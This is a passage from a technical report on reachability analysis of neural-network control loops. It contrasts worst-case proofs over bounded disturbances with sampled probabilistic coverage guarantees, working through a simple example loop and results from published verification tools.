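# Bounded versus random disturbances in sampled reachability of learned controllers

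## Bounded disturbances, random disturbances and reachable sets

Reachability analysis is the part of control theory that determines which states a dynamical system can reach over a period of time. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment (for a drone, its position, tilt and velocities). Engineers check whether the reachable states include any they want to rule out, such as a collision. This check is harder when the controller is learned, meaning that it is a function, usually a neural network, whose parameters come from training. An engineer cannot tell from reading those parameters where the system will be after the controller has steered it for fifty steps.

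Sound methods prove a statement about every disturbance in a bounded set, while sampling methods draw runs from a probability distribution over disturbances and support a statement about the fraction of runs that behave well. The two results are easy to confuse because both describe a region in which the state "stays".

### The closed loop and its reachable set

Time advances in steps. At step k the controller π takes in the state x(k) and puts out an input u(k) = π(x(k)), and the system moves to

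x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), w(k)).

Here f is the dynamics of the system, and w(k) is the disturbance, an input that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind. The system and its controller together are called the closed loop, because each acts on the other's output.

The initial set X₀ contains the states in which a run may start. The disturbance set D contains the disturbance sequences that may act on the loop, with one value per step. The reachable set Xₖ contains every state the loop can be in at step k, from some initial state in X₀ under some sequence in D. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) uses the same definition for continuous time, with a disturbance signal in place of the sequence.

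Often D only restricts each step's disturbance to a fixed set W. The reachable set is then built one step at a time, with Xₖ₊₁ consisting of every f(x, π(x), w) for x in Xₖ and w in W. *Forward projections under a fixed plan* (LaValle, 2020) gives this recursion for a robot that follows a fixed plan, and a trained controller is such a plan.

The example throughout is a small loop whose state x is a single number that starts at 0. Its dynamics are x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where each disturbance w(k) lies between -0.1 and 0.1, and a run lasts 50 steps. The controller is a network with two neurons, u = -0.1 ReLU(x) + 0.1 ReLU(-x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Only the first neuron is active when x is positive, and only the second when x is negative. The output is -0.1x in both cases, so the closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + w(k).

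This loop is simple enough to solve exactly without special methods, so its exact answer can be used to check other answers. After one step the state can be anywhere between -0.1 and 0.1, after two steps between -0.19 and 0.19, and after k steps between -(1 - 0.9ᵏ) and 1 - 0.9ᵏ. At step 50 the reachable set is the interval from about -0.995 to 0.995. Without the controller, the same disturbances could carry the state as far as 5 in either direction by then. The interval from -1 to 1 is a sound over-approximation, meaning a set proved to contain the whole reachable set. The proof is that 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1, so no allowed disturbance can push the state out of that interval.

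### A set of possibilities, or frequencies as well

For more than half a century, control theorists have described unknown disturbances either as random processes or as members of bounded sets. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, noted that the usual practice was to use random processes and optimise average performance. They instead assumed only that the disturbances belonged to given bounded sets, and looked for a controller that would keep the state where it should be under the worst combination of disturbances. They expected this approach to suit problems, such as spacecraft re-entry, where engineers can specify a set more easily than a probability or must meet a tolerance with certainty.

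The first description is nondeterministic uncertainty, in which the analyst has a set of possible values but no probabilities for them. The second is stochastic uncertainty, in which the analyst has a probability distribution over the values. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a section of the online edition of his textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2006), explains the difference through a robot that plays a game against "nature". Under both models the robot knows every move nature can make. Under the probabilistic model it has also gathered statistics on nature's moves over many trials, and it assumes that nature will keep behaving the same way. This extra knowledge can change which action is best. In LaValle's example, where each side has three actions, the robot's first action is the best choice in the worst case. The second has the lowest expected cost if nature's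 moves have probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, but the first does if the probabilities are 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10. LaValle allows that one can assume equal probabilities when there are no data, but he calls conclusions drawn that way dangerous.

Modeling random disturbances over a fifty-step run requires a joint distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole sequences and so determines how the disturbances at different steps are related. Two joint distributions can have the same distribution at every step but assign different probabilities to sequences. For example, suppose w(k) is uniformly distributed between -0.1 and 0.1 at each step k. It could be drawn independently at each step, or drawn once at the start and held for the whole run, like a steady wind of unknown strength.

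Published examples contain both kinds of choice. *DaDRA* (Mejia, Devonport and Arcak, 2021) describes a software library whose built-in disturbance is a weighted sum of fixed functions of time, such as a constant and some sine waves. The library draws the weights once, at the beginning of each run, so the disturbance at one moment carries information about the disturbance at the next. A quadrotor example in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) holds both inputs constant over a run and draws their values uniformly from two intervals. The runs are independent of one another, as the statistics require, but the inputs at different moments within a run are not.

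LaValle's multi-step model in *Model Definition* (2020) assumes that nature is Markovian, meaning that the probabilities of its next action depend only on the current state and action. Disturbances drawn afresh at each step satisfy this assumption, but a disturbance held constant over the run does not unless the state is extended to include it, because its next value depends on its previous one.

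Sets can also link the steps, though less finely. In a companion paper on estimating a system's state, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) consider two constraints on the disturbance. The first limits it at each instant separately, and the second limits its total "energy" over the whole run, so a large early disturbance leaves less for later. The running example has only the first constraint, so D contains every list of fifty numbers between -0.1 and 0.1.

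### The two claims side by side

Let R be a region that someone proposes for the state at step 50. Two different claims about it are possible.

| | Worst-case claim | Coverage claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | For all initial states and disturbance sequences, the state stays in R. | With confidence 1-β, a new run stays in R with probability at least 1-ε. |
| Operator | One quantifier, "for all" | Two probabilities, 1-ε and 1-β |
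| What it ranges over | Every initial state in X₀ and every sequence in D | 1-ε: new runs from the sampling distribution, with R fixed. 1-β: the batches of samples that the analyst might have drawn |
| A single run that ends outside R | Refutes the claim | Is compatible with the claim if ε is above 0 |

The sampling distribution is the joint distribution from which the analyst draws initial states and disturbance sequences. The violation probability is the probability that a new run from this distribution leaves R, and coverage is one minus this probability. The analyst estimates the violation probability from finitely many runs and states an upper bound on it. The letter ε denotes both the violation probability and the stated bound.

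The confidence parameter β bounds the probability of drawing a misleading batch of sample runs. A batch may happen to contain none of the unusual runs, and an ε based on it would then be too small. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak write the guarantee as Pᴺ(V(R) > ε) ≤ β, where V(R) is the violation probability and Pᴺ is the probability over N independent sample runs. This is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, in which "probably" refers to β and "approximately" to ε.

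Which samples β refers to depends on the method. When the analyst fits R to the samples themselves, β ranges over the samples used for fitting. When the analyst fixes R first and then tests it on fresh runs, β ranges over the fresh runs. (The sections on sampling methods will come to how either procedure yields a value of ε.)

β is usually much smaller than ε and less informative about the system. Mejia and colleagues computed a region for a chaotic oscillator with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, and described the result as having "a 1 in a billion chance of failure". Failure here means drawing an unrepresentative batch of samples. Even if the batch is representative, the guarantee allows one new run in twenty to end outside the region.

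The worst-case claim has no such allowance, but it does have conditions. In their 2025 paper, Dietrich and colleagues describe control theory's conventional guarantee as 100% certain, subject to accurate modelling information. If a gust of 0.12 hits the example loop, the assumed bound of 0.1 was wrong and the proof does not apply to that run.

When its conditions hold, the worst-case claim is stronger than the probabilistic one. If every sequence in D keeps the state in R, then the violation probability of R is zero under any distribution over those sequences, even if the disturbances at different steps are dependent. But zero violation probability under one distribution does not imply that every sequence in D keeps the state in R.

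Some have long suspected that describing disturbances by a set implicitly assumes a probability model. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, points out that virtually any decision made by worst-case analysis would also follow from some prior distribution heavily weighted towards bad outcomes, and he asks what could justify that prior. This is a fair question for an engineer who rejects a controller because one simulated sequence ends badly. It does not affect the claim about R, which is true or false whatever probabilities are assigned to the disturbances.

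### From a sampling distribution to final states

In the closed loop, the initial state and the disturbance sequence determine the final state. A sampling distribution over initial states and disturbance sequences therefore produces a distribution over final states, called its pushforward through the loop. The probability that the final state lies in a region is the total probability of all pairs of initial state and disturbance sequence that lead there.

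LaValle works through a small example in which a robot on the number line starts at 0 and tries to move two units to the right at each step, while nature adds -1, 0 or 1. In *Nondeterministic forward projections* (2020) he computes the set of possible positions after two steps, which is {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. In *Probabilistic forward projections* (2020) he gives each of nature's moves probability 1/3, independently at each step, and the same five positions get probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The middle is likelier because three pairs of nature's moves add up to 0, while only one pair adds up to 2. The set {3, 4, 5} therefore has a coverage of 7/9, although the robot can also end up at 2 or 6. The gap between the likely positions and the possible ones widens with time. After ten steps the robot can be anywhere from 10 to 30, but the probability that it is at 30 is only 1 in 59,049, since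 nature has to add 1 at every step.

The loop with the two-neuron controller behaves the same way. Its state at step 50 is a weighted sum of the fifty disturbances, in which the latest has weight 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. For a run to end near 0.995, almost all the disturbances with non-negligible weight must be close to 0.1. Independent uniform draws mostly cancel, and the final state has a standard deviation of about 0.13. The interval from -0.34 to 0.34 then holds slightly more than 99% of the distribution, though it is only about a third as long as the reachable set. It therefore satisfies the coverage claim with ε = 0.01 but not the worst-case claim.

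The 99% figure comes from the exact distribution, so it has no sampling error. It is as if the analyst had drawn infinitely many runs and could set β to zero. More samples would give a better estimate of that interval's coverage and confirm that it is about 99%.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak describe the final state as a random variable whose support, the smallest closed set with probability one, is the reachable set. This is exactly right for the example loop with independent uniform draws, because every subinterval of the reachable set, however close to the end, has positive probability. A closed region with a violation probability of exactly zero would therefore have to contain the whole reachable set. But if ε is positive, R may omit any part of the reachable set whose total probability is at most ε, and a part with small probability can still be large.

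If a single uniform draw, held for all fifty steps, replaces the fresh draws, the disturbances no longer cancel and the final state is uniform over the whole reachable set. The coverage of the interval from -0.34 to 0.34 drops from 99% to 34%, although the controller, the bounds and the distribution of each single disturbance are unchanged.

### Disturbances that react to the state

So far the disturbance sequence has been fixed before the run starts. But some disturbances depend on what the system does during the run. For example, an opponent can watch the system and respond, and the wind on a drone can grow stronger as it climbs. One might expect such a disturbance to drive the loop to states that no sequence fixed in advance could reach.

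A disturbance that reacts to the state cannot reach any state that a fixed sequence cannot, provided that it keeps to the same limits. In any run with a reacting disturbance, the values it took, w(0), w(1), ..., w(49), form a sequence in D. If the loop restarts from the same initial state with this sequence fixed in advance, the state and disturbance at step 0 are the same as before, so the state at step 1 is too. The controller then responds in the same way, and the argument repeats until the end of the run. This requires the controller to be a fixed function of the state. If the controller has memory, that memory must count as part of the state, and if it makes random choices, those must count among the disturbances.

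Bertsekas and Rhodes define success as keeping the state in the target for all possible disturbance sequences. They then remark that one must treat nature as an active adversary who picks each disturbance with full knowledge of the moves so far. They can move between these two formulations because the two are equivalent when the control law is already fixed.

The graph in *Graph representations of a plan* (LaValle, 2020) has a point for each state and an arrow for each transition that is possible under the plan. Following the arrows gives the reachable set, but computing probabilities also requires a number on each arrow. A disturbance that reacts to the state can choose among the arrows at each point but adds none, so the numbers change but the reachable set does not.

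The example loop shows how much they can change. Suppose each disturbance has a random size, uniform between 0 and 0.1, and always pushes the state further from 0, with a fair coin deciding the direction of the first push. Its distribution depends only on the current state, so it still satisfies LaValle's Markov assumption. Each w(k) on its own is still uniform between -0.1 and 0.1, because the coin makes both signs equally likely. The reachable set at step 50 is also still the interval from -0.995 to 0.995. But the pushes in a run now add up, so the final state is typically about 0.5 away from 0. The interval from -0.34 to 0.34 now contains fewer than 1% of the runs, compared with more than 99% under independent draws.

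## The case for covering every disturbance in a bounded set

Under three different distributions, the interval from -0.34 to 0.34 had a coverage of 99%, 34% and less than 1%, while the reachable set of the example loop stayed the same. Defenders of worst-case analysis take this as a reason to prove statements about the reachable set. They think a safety proof should not depend on how often a dangerous disturbance occurs, because that frequency may be unknown, may change once the system is in service, or may be under an opponent's control.

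A collision-avoidance benchmark shows why it matters to cover every disturbance. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of an annual friendly competition among tools that verify neural-network control loops. In the VerticalCAS benchmark, neural networks advise a pilot every second on whether to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow much of this advice with any of three accelerations. Whatever the pilot chooses, the aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below another one at each of ten steps. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, proved that it keeps this distance if the pilot always takes the middle acceleration. They also found that it does not if the pilot always takes the acceleration that brings the two aircraft closer. To estimate the risk, an analyst would have to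 know how often pilots respond that way, which the designers of the advisory system do not decide.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes safety as a zero-sum game in which the controller maximises a safety margin against the worst disturbance in a bounded set. Solving this game directly is intractable when the state has many dimensions, so some researchers approximate the solution by training a control policy and a disturbance policy against each other. This training can produce a strong disturbance policy, but it does not prove that no stronger one exists. Once the controller is fixed, only the disturbance can vary, and the question becomes which states the system can reach.

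A worst-case proof can also hold for more steps than a coverage claim. The example loop's state stays in the interval from -1 to 1 for any number of steps. Under independent uniform draws, the state will eventually leave any smaller interval around 0, even one that contains 99% of the final states at step 50.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a system as safe if, from every initial state and under every admissible perturbation, it reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe states at each step. This definition does not depend on how often any initial state or perturbation occurs.

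### Set propagation through a neural controller

The disturbance set D contains infinitely many sequences, so no analysis can go through them one by one. Set propagation handles them together. It starts from the initial set and repeats four operations:

1. Enclose the network's outputs, by finding a set that contains π(x) for every state x in the current set.
2. Apply the dynamics to the current set and the set of outputs.
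3. Add every disturbance in W.
4. Take the result as the current set for the next time step.

These operations may add states that the loop cannot reach, but they must include every state that it can. So if the current set contains Xₖ, the next one contains Xₖ₊₁, and by induction the last set contains every state the loop can be in at the end.

In the running example, suppose the current set is the interval from -r to r. The two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x), each range from 0 to r. The controller multiplies the first by -0.1 and the second by 0.1, so its output u ranges exactly from -0.1r to 0.1r. The dynamics then add u to x. Adding their upper bounds, 0.1r and r, gives 1.1r, and the disturbance adds up to 0.1 more, so the new radius is 1.1r + 0.1.

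Starting from r = 0, this rule gives radii of 0.1, 0.21 and 0.331, and in general 1.1ᵏ - 1 after k steps. At step 50 the radius is about 116. The interval from -116 to 116 contains the reachable set, so the answer is sound. But without any controller, the disturbances could have moved the state no farther than 5.

The error comes from the second operation, which allows x = r to occur with u = 0.1r, although the network's output at x = r is -0.1r. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) explain in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* that substituting the network's full output range into the dynamics in effect turns the controller into an adversary. This method gives the same result for the example controller and for one with the opposite sign, u = 0.1x, because both have the same range of outputs over the interval from -r to r. The opposite controller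 pushes the state away from 0, and 116 is the exact radius for its loop.

### Keeping the state and the control together

A better analysis keeps each output matched to its state, for example by splitting the interval at 0. On the positive half, only the first neuron is active, so u = -0.1x and x + u = 0.9x. The same equations hold on the negative half. The new radius is therefore 0.9r + 0.1. Applying this rule 50 times from r = 0 gives the exact radius of the reachable set, about 0.995.

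Splitting at every neuron soon becomes impractical, since n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. Many tools therefore put each neuron's output between two straight lines, which give bounds on u that still depend on x. Over the interval from -r to r, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + r)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the same way, ReLU(-x) lies between -αx and (r - x)/2. The first neuron enters u with a minus sign, so the upper bound on u uses the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second:

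u ≤ -0.1αx + 0.05(r - x).

Adding x to both sides gives x + u ≤ (0.95 - 0.1α)x + 0.05r. The right-hand side is largest at x = r, where it equals (1 - 0.1α)r. The lower bound is the negative of this. Every choice of α is sound, but the choice greatly affects the bound over 50 steps.

| How the analysis relates u to x | Radius after one more step | Radius at step 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent intervals | 1.1r + 0.1 | 116 |
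| Straight lines, α = 0 | r + 0.1 | 5 |
| Straight lines, α = 1/2 | 0.95r + 0.1 | 1.85 |
| Straight lines, α = 1, or a split at 0 | 0.9r + 0.1 | 0.995 |

With α = 0, the bound is the same as if there were no controller. Verification tools can adjust such slopes automatically by following the gradient of the bound, as Akinwande and colleagues describe.

When the state has several coordinates, an analysis can also lose the relations between them. The default method of Akinwande and colleagues puts an axis-aligned box around the set after each step. If a loop with two coordinates rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step, a square of initial states keeps its size, but the box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide. Because each box is computed from the one before, the box after 50 steps is more than 33 million times as wide as the initial square, even with no disturbance. Their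 tighter method keeps the bounds as linear functions of the initial state and all the disturbances so far, which preserves the relations between coordinates and between steps.

This precision takes computing time. Jafarpour and colleagues note that methods that combine approximations of the network and the dynamics often scale poorly to large systems. Their compromise uses linear bounds on the network and bounds on how fast the dynamics change with the state and the input. They tested it on a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

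### Sets that touch the unsafe region

Suppose the example loop is unsafe when the state is 2 or more away from 0. The bounds of 0.995 and 1.85 prove that it is safe. The bounds of 5 and 116 overlap the unsafe region, but the states in the overlap may be ones that the analysis added, so these bounds do not show whether the loop is safe. Akinwande and colleagues call such a result inconclusive.

Proving that a loop is unsafe requires an actual run that fails. If the unsafe region began at 0.9, a disturbance of 0.1 at every step would bring the state there by step 22. Sound tools often look for such runs by random sampling, which can help refute a worst-case claim but cannot prove one. For most of the competition's benchmarks, CORA first simulates random runs, and if one violates the specification, it recomputes that run with sets to confirm the violation.

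If a tool finds neither a proof nor a failing run, it can split the set into pieces and analyse each one separately. Bounds over a smaller piece are tighter, and the whole set is safe if every piece is. But the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of coordinates.

### What sound tools verified in 2026

In the 2026 competition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. In one of the larger benchmarks, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has to bring a quadrotor with twelve state variables to a given altitude within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach cut the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the initial set a hundred times narrower in each uncertain coordinate.

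A spacecraft-docking benchmark with only four state variables remains unsolved. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew out of control over the 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft and is nonlinear in the state variables. The specification cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's bounds on the position grew too.

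Training also affects how hard a controller is to verify. In a navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller from standard training and about 2 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states to make it more robust. Designers can therefore reduce conservatism by changing the controller as well as the analysis.

These results are a real advance on the interval calculation that gave 116, but they come from small problems. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons. Most of the uncertainty is in the initial state, and only one benchmark, a simple car model called Unicycle, has a disturbance term in its equations, with a size of at most 0.0001. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) also judge that such methods still scale poorly to many state variables and long runs.

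### What the proof assumes

A sound proof needs a disturbance bound that holds, a correct model and correct arithmetic.

The bound is often the hardest assumption to justify. Xu and colleagues take the disturbance set to be a known box, which is reasonable in a mathematical problem, but an engineer still has to find the box. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a neural network estimates the state from camera images or laser scans. The disturbance is the network's error. The paper points out that a worst-case bound has to hold at every step and that obtaining one may require strong assumptions. In one earlier analysis of camera-based controllers, the researchers picked the bound by hand, and Geng and colleagues conclude that the analysis could not give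 a formal guarantee.

An engineer who is unsure of the bound can use a larger one. In the example loop, the reachable radius at step 50 is about ten times the bound, so raising the bound from 0.1 to 0.15 raises the radius from 0.995 to about 1.49. The larger reachable set stays clear of an unsafe region that starts at 2, but overlaps one that starts at 1.2.

Some noise models, such as the Gaussian, give positive probability to disturbances beyond any finite bound. If Gaussian noise acts on every coordinate, the loop can reach any state in one step, so the reachable set is the whole state space. An analyst can truncate the distribution, but the proof then covers only the runs whose disturbances all stay within the cutoff. If the disturbances in the example were independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 4% of fifty-step runs would contain at least one disturbance larger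 than 0.1. Real gusts have finite strength and the Gaussian is only a convenient approximation, so some bound exists, but the proof needs its value.

The disturbance set also determines how the disturbance may vary during a run. For the Unicycle benchmark, the developers of JuliaReach modelled the disturbance as an unknown constant. A proof under that assumption does not cover disturbances that change over time within the same limits. This would not matter in the running example, because a constant disturbance of 0.1 is the worst case. It would matter if the controller overcorrected, as in the loop x(k+1) = -0.9x(k) + w(k). Disturbances that switch sign at every step can then take the state to 0.995 at step 50, while a constant one can take it only to about 0.05.

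An error in the model can also change the verdict. In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Three tools proved that the pendulum meets its specification. The immrax developers assumed that the controller reacts continuously, and found a run that violates the specification. Akinwande and colleagues, who replaced the pendulum's continuous motion with discrete steps, also list the specification as not holding. These results do not contradict each other, because they concern three different closed loops, at most one of which can match a given physical pendulum.

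Finally, computers round numbers, which can make a computed interval slightly too small, and the error can grow over many steps. Interval arithmetic prevents this by rounding the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. JuliaReach uses it for the dynamics.

### When the model is unknown

If the analyst has no model, a worst-case set has to cover every model that could have produced the data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, measured how large such sets become. They used a linear system with five state variables, runs of five steps, inputs from a fixed set and no neural controller.

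Huang and colleagues tested matrix-zonotope reachability as their worst-case method and gave it the true noise bound. A zonotope is a symmetric shape formed by adding line segments, and a matrix zonotope is the same kind of set with matrices in place of points. From the recorded runs and the noise bound, the method computes a matrix zonotope containing every linear model consistent with both. It then applies all these models to the current set at each step.

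Their own method received no information about the noise. It fits one model to 100 runs and uses another 100 to calibrate how far the state strays from the model's predictions. The resulting sets have a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05 for the whole run.

The comparison was repeated on 20 data sets for each of two noise types. In the first, the noise moves all five coordinates by the same amount, at most 0.005, and the matrix-zonotope sets were on average 2.6 times as large by volume as the calibrated sets. In the second, each coordinate has its own independent noise of up to 0.0173, and the matrix-zonotope sets were on average 4.7 × 10⁷ times as large. Volume in five dimensions exaggerates differences in width. If the sets had the same shape, the matrix-zonotope sets would be about 1.2 and 34 times as wide, but a factor of 34 is still enough to make most safety checks inconclusive.

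The second ratio is so large because the uncertainty about the model multiplies the current set at every step, so a larger set adds more uncertainty and grows further at the next step. Between the first and the fifth step, the volume of the matrix-zonotope sets grew by a factor of 3.1 million, and that of the calibrated sets by a factor of 2.2. The second noise type is stronger and can act in five directions, so presumably many more models fit the data. More data hardly helped. Increasing the number of runs from 30 to 200 reduced the final volume by 1.3% for the first noise type and 16% for the second.

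The same thing happens in the example loop if an analyst knows only that the factor, which is actually 0.9, lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The radius then grows by the rule 1.1r + 0.1 and again reaches 116 at step 50. Most of the ratio of 4.7 × 10⁷ therefore comes from not knowing the model, rather than from covering every disturbance. With the true model and noise bound, the exact reachable set could be computed.

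Huang and colleagues stress that the two kinds of set also have different guarantees. The matrix-zonotope sets have to contain every run whose noise stays within the bound, however rarely such noise occurs, while the guarantee for the calibrated sets allows up to 5% of runs to leave them. For the first noise type, both methods' sets contained all 10,000 test runs, so the test could not show this difference.

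## The case for a coverage guarantee under a stated distribution

An analyst who works from samples needs only a simulator that can start the loop from a random initial state, apply a random disturbance sequence and return the final state. A model is unnecessary, as is the noise bound that the matrix-zonotope method required. The analyst states the distribution and performs many independent runs.

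Dietrich and colleagues (2025) justify this approach by saying that it needs little or no prior information about the system and takes little computation. They describe the resulting PAC guarantee as generally recognised to be the strongest available under such weak assumptions.

Runs alone cannot give a stronger guarantee. Suppose a loop leaves the region R in one run out of a million. A thousand runs will almost certainly all stay inside R, and no calculation on those runs can distinguish this loop from one that never leaves, so ε cannot be zero. The confidence parameter β cannot be zero either, because even a loop that leaves R half the time has a tiny chance of staying inside for a thousand runs in a row.

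### Testing a fixed set on fresh runs

The simplest way to obtain ε is the holdout method. The analyst first chooses a region R by any means, such as fitting it to earlier runs or guessing, then draws M fresh runs and counts how many end outside R.

Suppose that none of them does. If v is the true violation probability of R, each fresh run stays inside with probability 1-v. Because the runs are independent, all M stay inside with probability (1-v)ᴹ, which is at most e⁻ᵛᴹ. If v were larger than ln(1/β)/M, this probability would be smaller than β. After M runs without a violation, the analyst can therefore state

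ε = ln(1/β)/M

with confidence 1-β.

If 1,500 runs of the example loop with independent uniform disturbances all end between -0.5 and 0.5, and β = 10⁻⁹, then ln(1/β) is about 20.7 and ε is about 0.014. The interval's true violation probability is about 1 in 20,000, hundreds of times smaller. The gap comes from the limited number of runs, not from the derivation. A loop that left the interval in 1.3% of runs would still pass all 1,500 tests with a probability of about three in a billion, which is greater than β, so the runs cannot rule it out at this confidence.

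If k of the fresh runs end outside R, the analyst uses the binomial distribution. The probability of at most k violations in M runs is

B(k, M, v) = Σ C(M, j) vʲ(1-v)ᴹ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of M. The bound ε is the largest v for which this probability is still at least β. The interval from -0.34 to 0.34, for example, has a true violation probability of just under 1%, so about 13 of 1,500 runs should end outside it. If exactly 13 do, ε is about 0.032. A run outside R makes the bound larger, but the guarantee remains valid.

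The best argument for sampling is that these formulas contain only the number of runs, the number of violations and β, so ε does not depend separately on the number of state variables, the size of the network or the form of the dynamics. For the controller with two neurons, 1,500 runs without a violation give ε = 0.014. They would give the same value for a controller with a million neurons, or for the spacecraft-docking benchmark, where CORA's computed set grew out of control.

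Under these formulas, increasing confidence takes far fewer additional runs than improving accuracy. With no violations and the same number of runs, lowering β from 0.01 to 10⁻⁹ makes ε only 4.5 times as large. Lowering ε to 0.001 at β = 10⁻⁹ takes about 20,700 runs without a violation, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 20.7 million.

### Fitting a set and counting the runs that determine it

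Scenario optimization obtains the region and its ε from the same runs. The analyst chooses a family of shapes, such as ellipsoids, and finds the smallest one that contains all N sampled final states. Every sampled state lies inside by construction, so the absence of violations among them is not evidence of coverage. The value of ε depends instead on how many of the runs determined the shape.

In the running example, the smallest interval containing the sampled final states depends only on the lowest and highest of them. Removing any other run would leave the interval unchanged, so those runs still carry information about its coverage. For a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, the probability that the true violation probability exceeds ε is at most B(d-1, N, ε). An interval has two endpoints, so d = 2, and setting this bound to β = 10⁻⁹ with N = 1,500 runs gives ε = 0.016.

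More flexible shapes often lead to nonconvex problems, for which this formula does not hold. For these problems, the "wait-and-judge" approach first finds a solution and then counts the support scenarios, which are the runs whose removal would change that solution. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) interprets their number as the complexity of the problem, and a higher number means a larger ε. In the version that Dietrich and colleagues tested, the analyst finds the support scenarios by removing each run in turn and solving the problem again, so 3,000 runs require solving it 3,000 more times.

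The 2019 paper also points out that wait-and-judge theory cannot make good use of runs that were not part of the fit. Such runs are common, either because the optimisation is too slow to include all the data or because new data arrive after the system enters service. The holdout method bases its guarantee on these runs.

Dietrich and colleagues compared the two approaches on two simulated systems, using a total of 3,000 runs per system and β = 10⁻⁹. The first was the Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two state variables. They randomized only its initial state, drawing it uniformly from a small square. The second was a quadrotor model with six state variables, for which they randomized the initial state and two constant inputs.

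| System | Method | Runs for fitting | Runs for testing | ε | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | Holdout | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.018 | 10-15 seconds |
| Duffing oscillator | Wait-and-judge | 3,000 | none | 0.035 | 22 minutes |
| Quadrotor | Holdout | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.019 | 35-50 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Wait-and-judge | 3,000 | none | 0.051 | 5.5 hours |

The holdout results depend on how the analyst divides the runs. For the oscillator, fitting the region to ten runs made it far too small. Most of the 2,990 test runs fell outside it, and ε rose to 0.776. With 2,990 runs for fitting and ten for testing, ε was 0.874, the lowest value ten test runs can give at this confidence, even with no violations.

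The table shows the best of nine divisions for each system. Strictly, an analyst who tries nine divisions and keeps the best should divide β by nine. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) raise this point about a similar comparison in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*. Dividing β by nine would add only about 0.0015 to the oscillator's 0.018. A more important limitation for this report is that neither system had a learned controller. The holdout proof still applies to a loop with a learned controller, but these experiments do not show how hard it is to fit a good region for such a loop.

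The holdout method also does not always give the smaller ε. For an interval in the example loop, scenario optimization gives ε = 0.008 when all 3,000 runs are used for fitting, while holding out half of them for testing gives 0.014 at best. The holdout method's advantage in the table comes from more complicated shapes, for which the scenario bound is loose.

Paccagnan and colleagues have since improved the scenario approach with an algorithm called Pick-to-Learn. It fits a region to a small part of the data, then finds the remaining run that lies farthest outside it. It adds this run to the fitting data, fits the region again and repeats until all the remaining runs lie inside. The fewer runs it adds, the smaller ε is. Every run contributes to both the region and its guarantee.

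A test of Pick-to-Learn on the Duffing oscillator used 2,000 runs and β = 0.01, and was repeated 20,000 times. The average ε was 0.034, which is not comparable with the values in the table because β is ten million times larger here. A typical region had an area of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for the holdout method and for conformal prediction at a similar ε. This improvement matters when every run is a real test flight, because an analyst with a fast simulator can draw more runs instead.

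### Using a high-ranked error as the threshold

With split conformal prediction, the analyst chooses ε first and then uses data to set the size of the region. Each run gets a score that measures how far it strays from what the analyst expected, such as the distance of the final state from 0 in the example loop. The analyst draws a set of calibration runs, sorts their scores and uses one of the highest as the threshold. The region contains every state whose score does not exceed the threshold.

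With 100 calibration runs and ε = 0.05, the standard rule sets the threshold at the fifth-largest score. If the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, the score of a new run is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the fifth-largest calibration score only if it takes one of the top five places, which has probability 5/101, slightly less than 5%. For the example loop with independent uniform disturbances, the threshold would be roughly 0.26.

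The same rule can cover a whole run, not just its last step. Huang and colleagues score each run by their fitted model's largest error at any step, measured in standard deviations for that step. One threshold therefore covers all the steps, and a longer run does not require more calibration runs.

The ranking argument does not use the shape of the distribution, so statisticians call the method distribution-free. Paccagnan and colleagues explain that the term means the analyst need not know the distribution that generated the data. The holdout and scenario bounds are distribution-free in the same sense. The guarantee still applies only to runs from the distribution that generated the data, so the source of that distribution matters, as the section on the choice of distribution explains.

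### Average coverage and the coverage of one set

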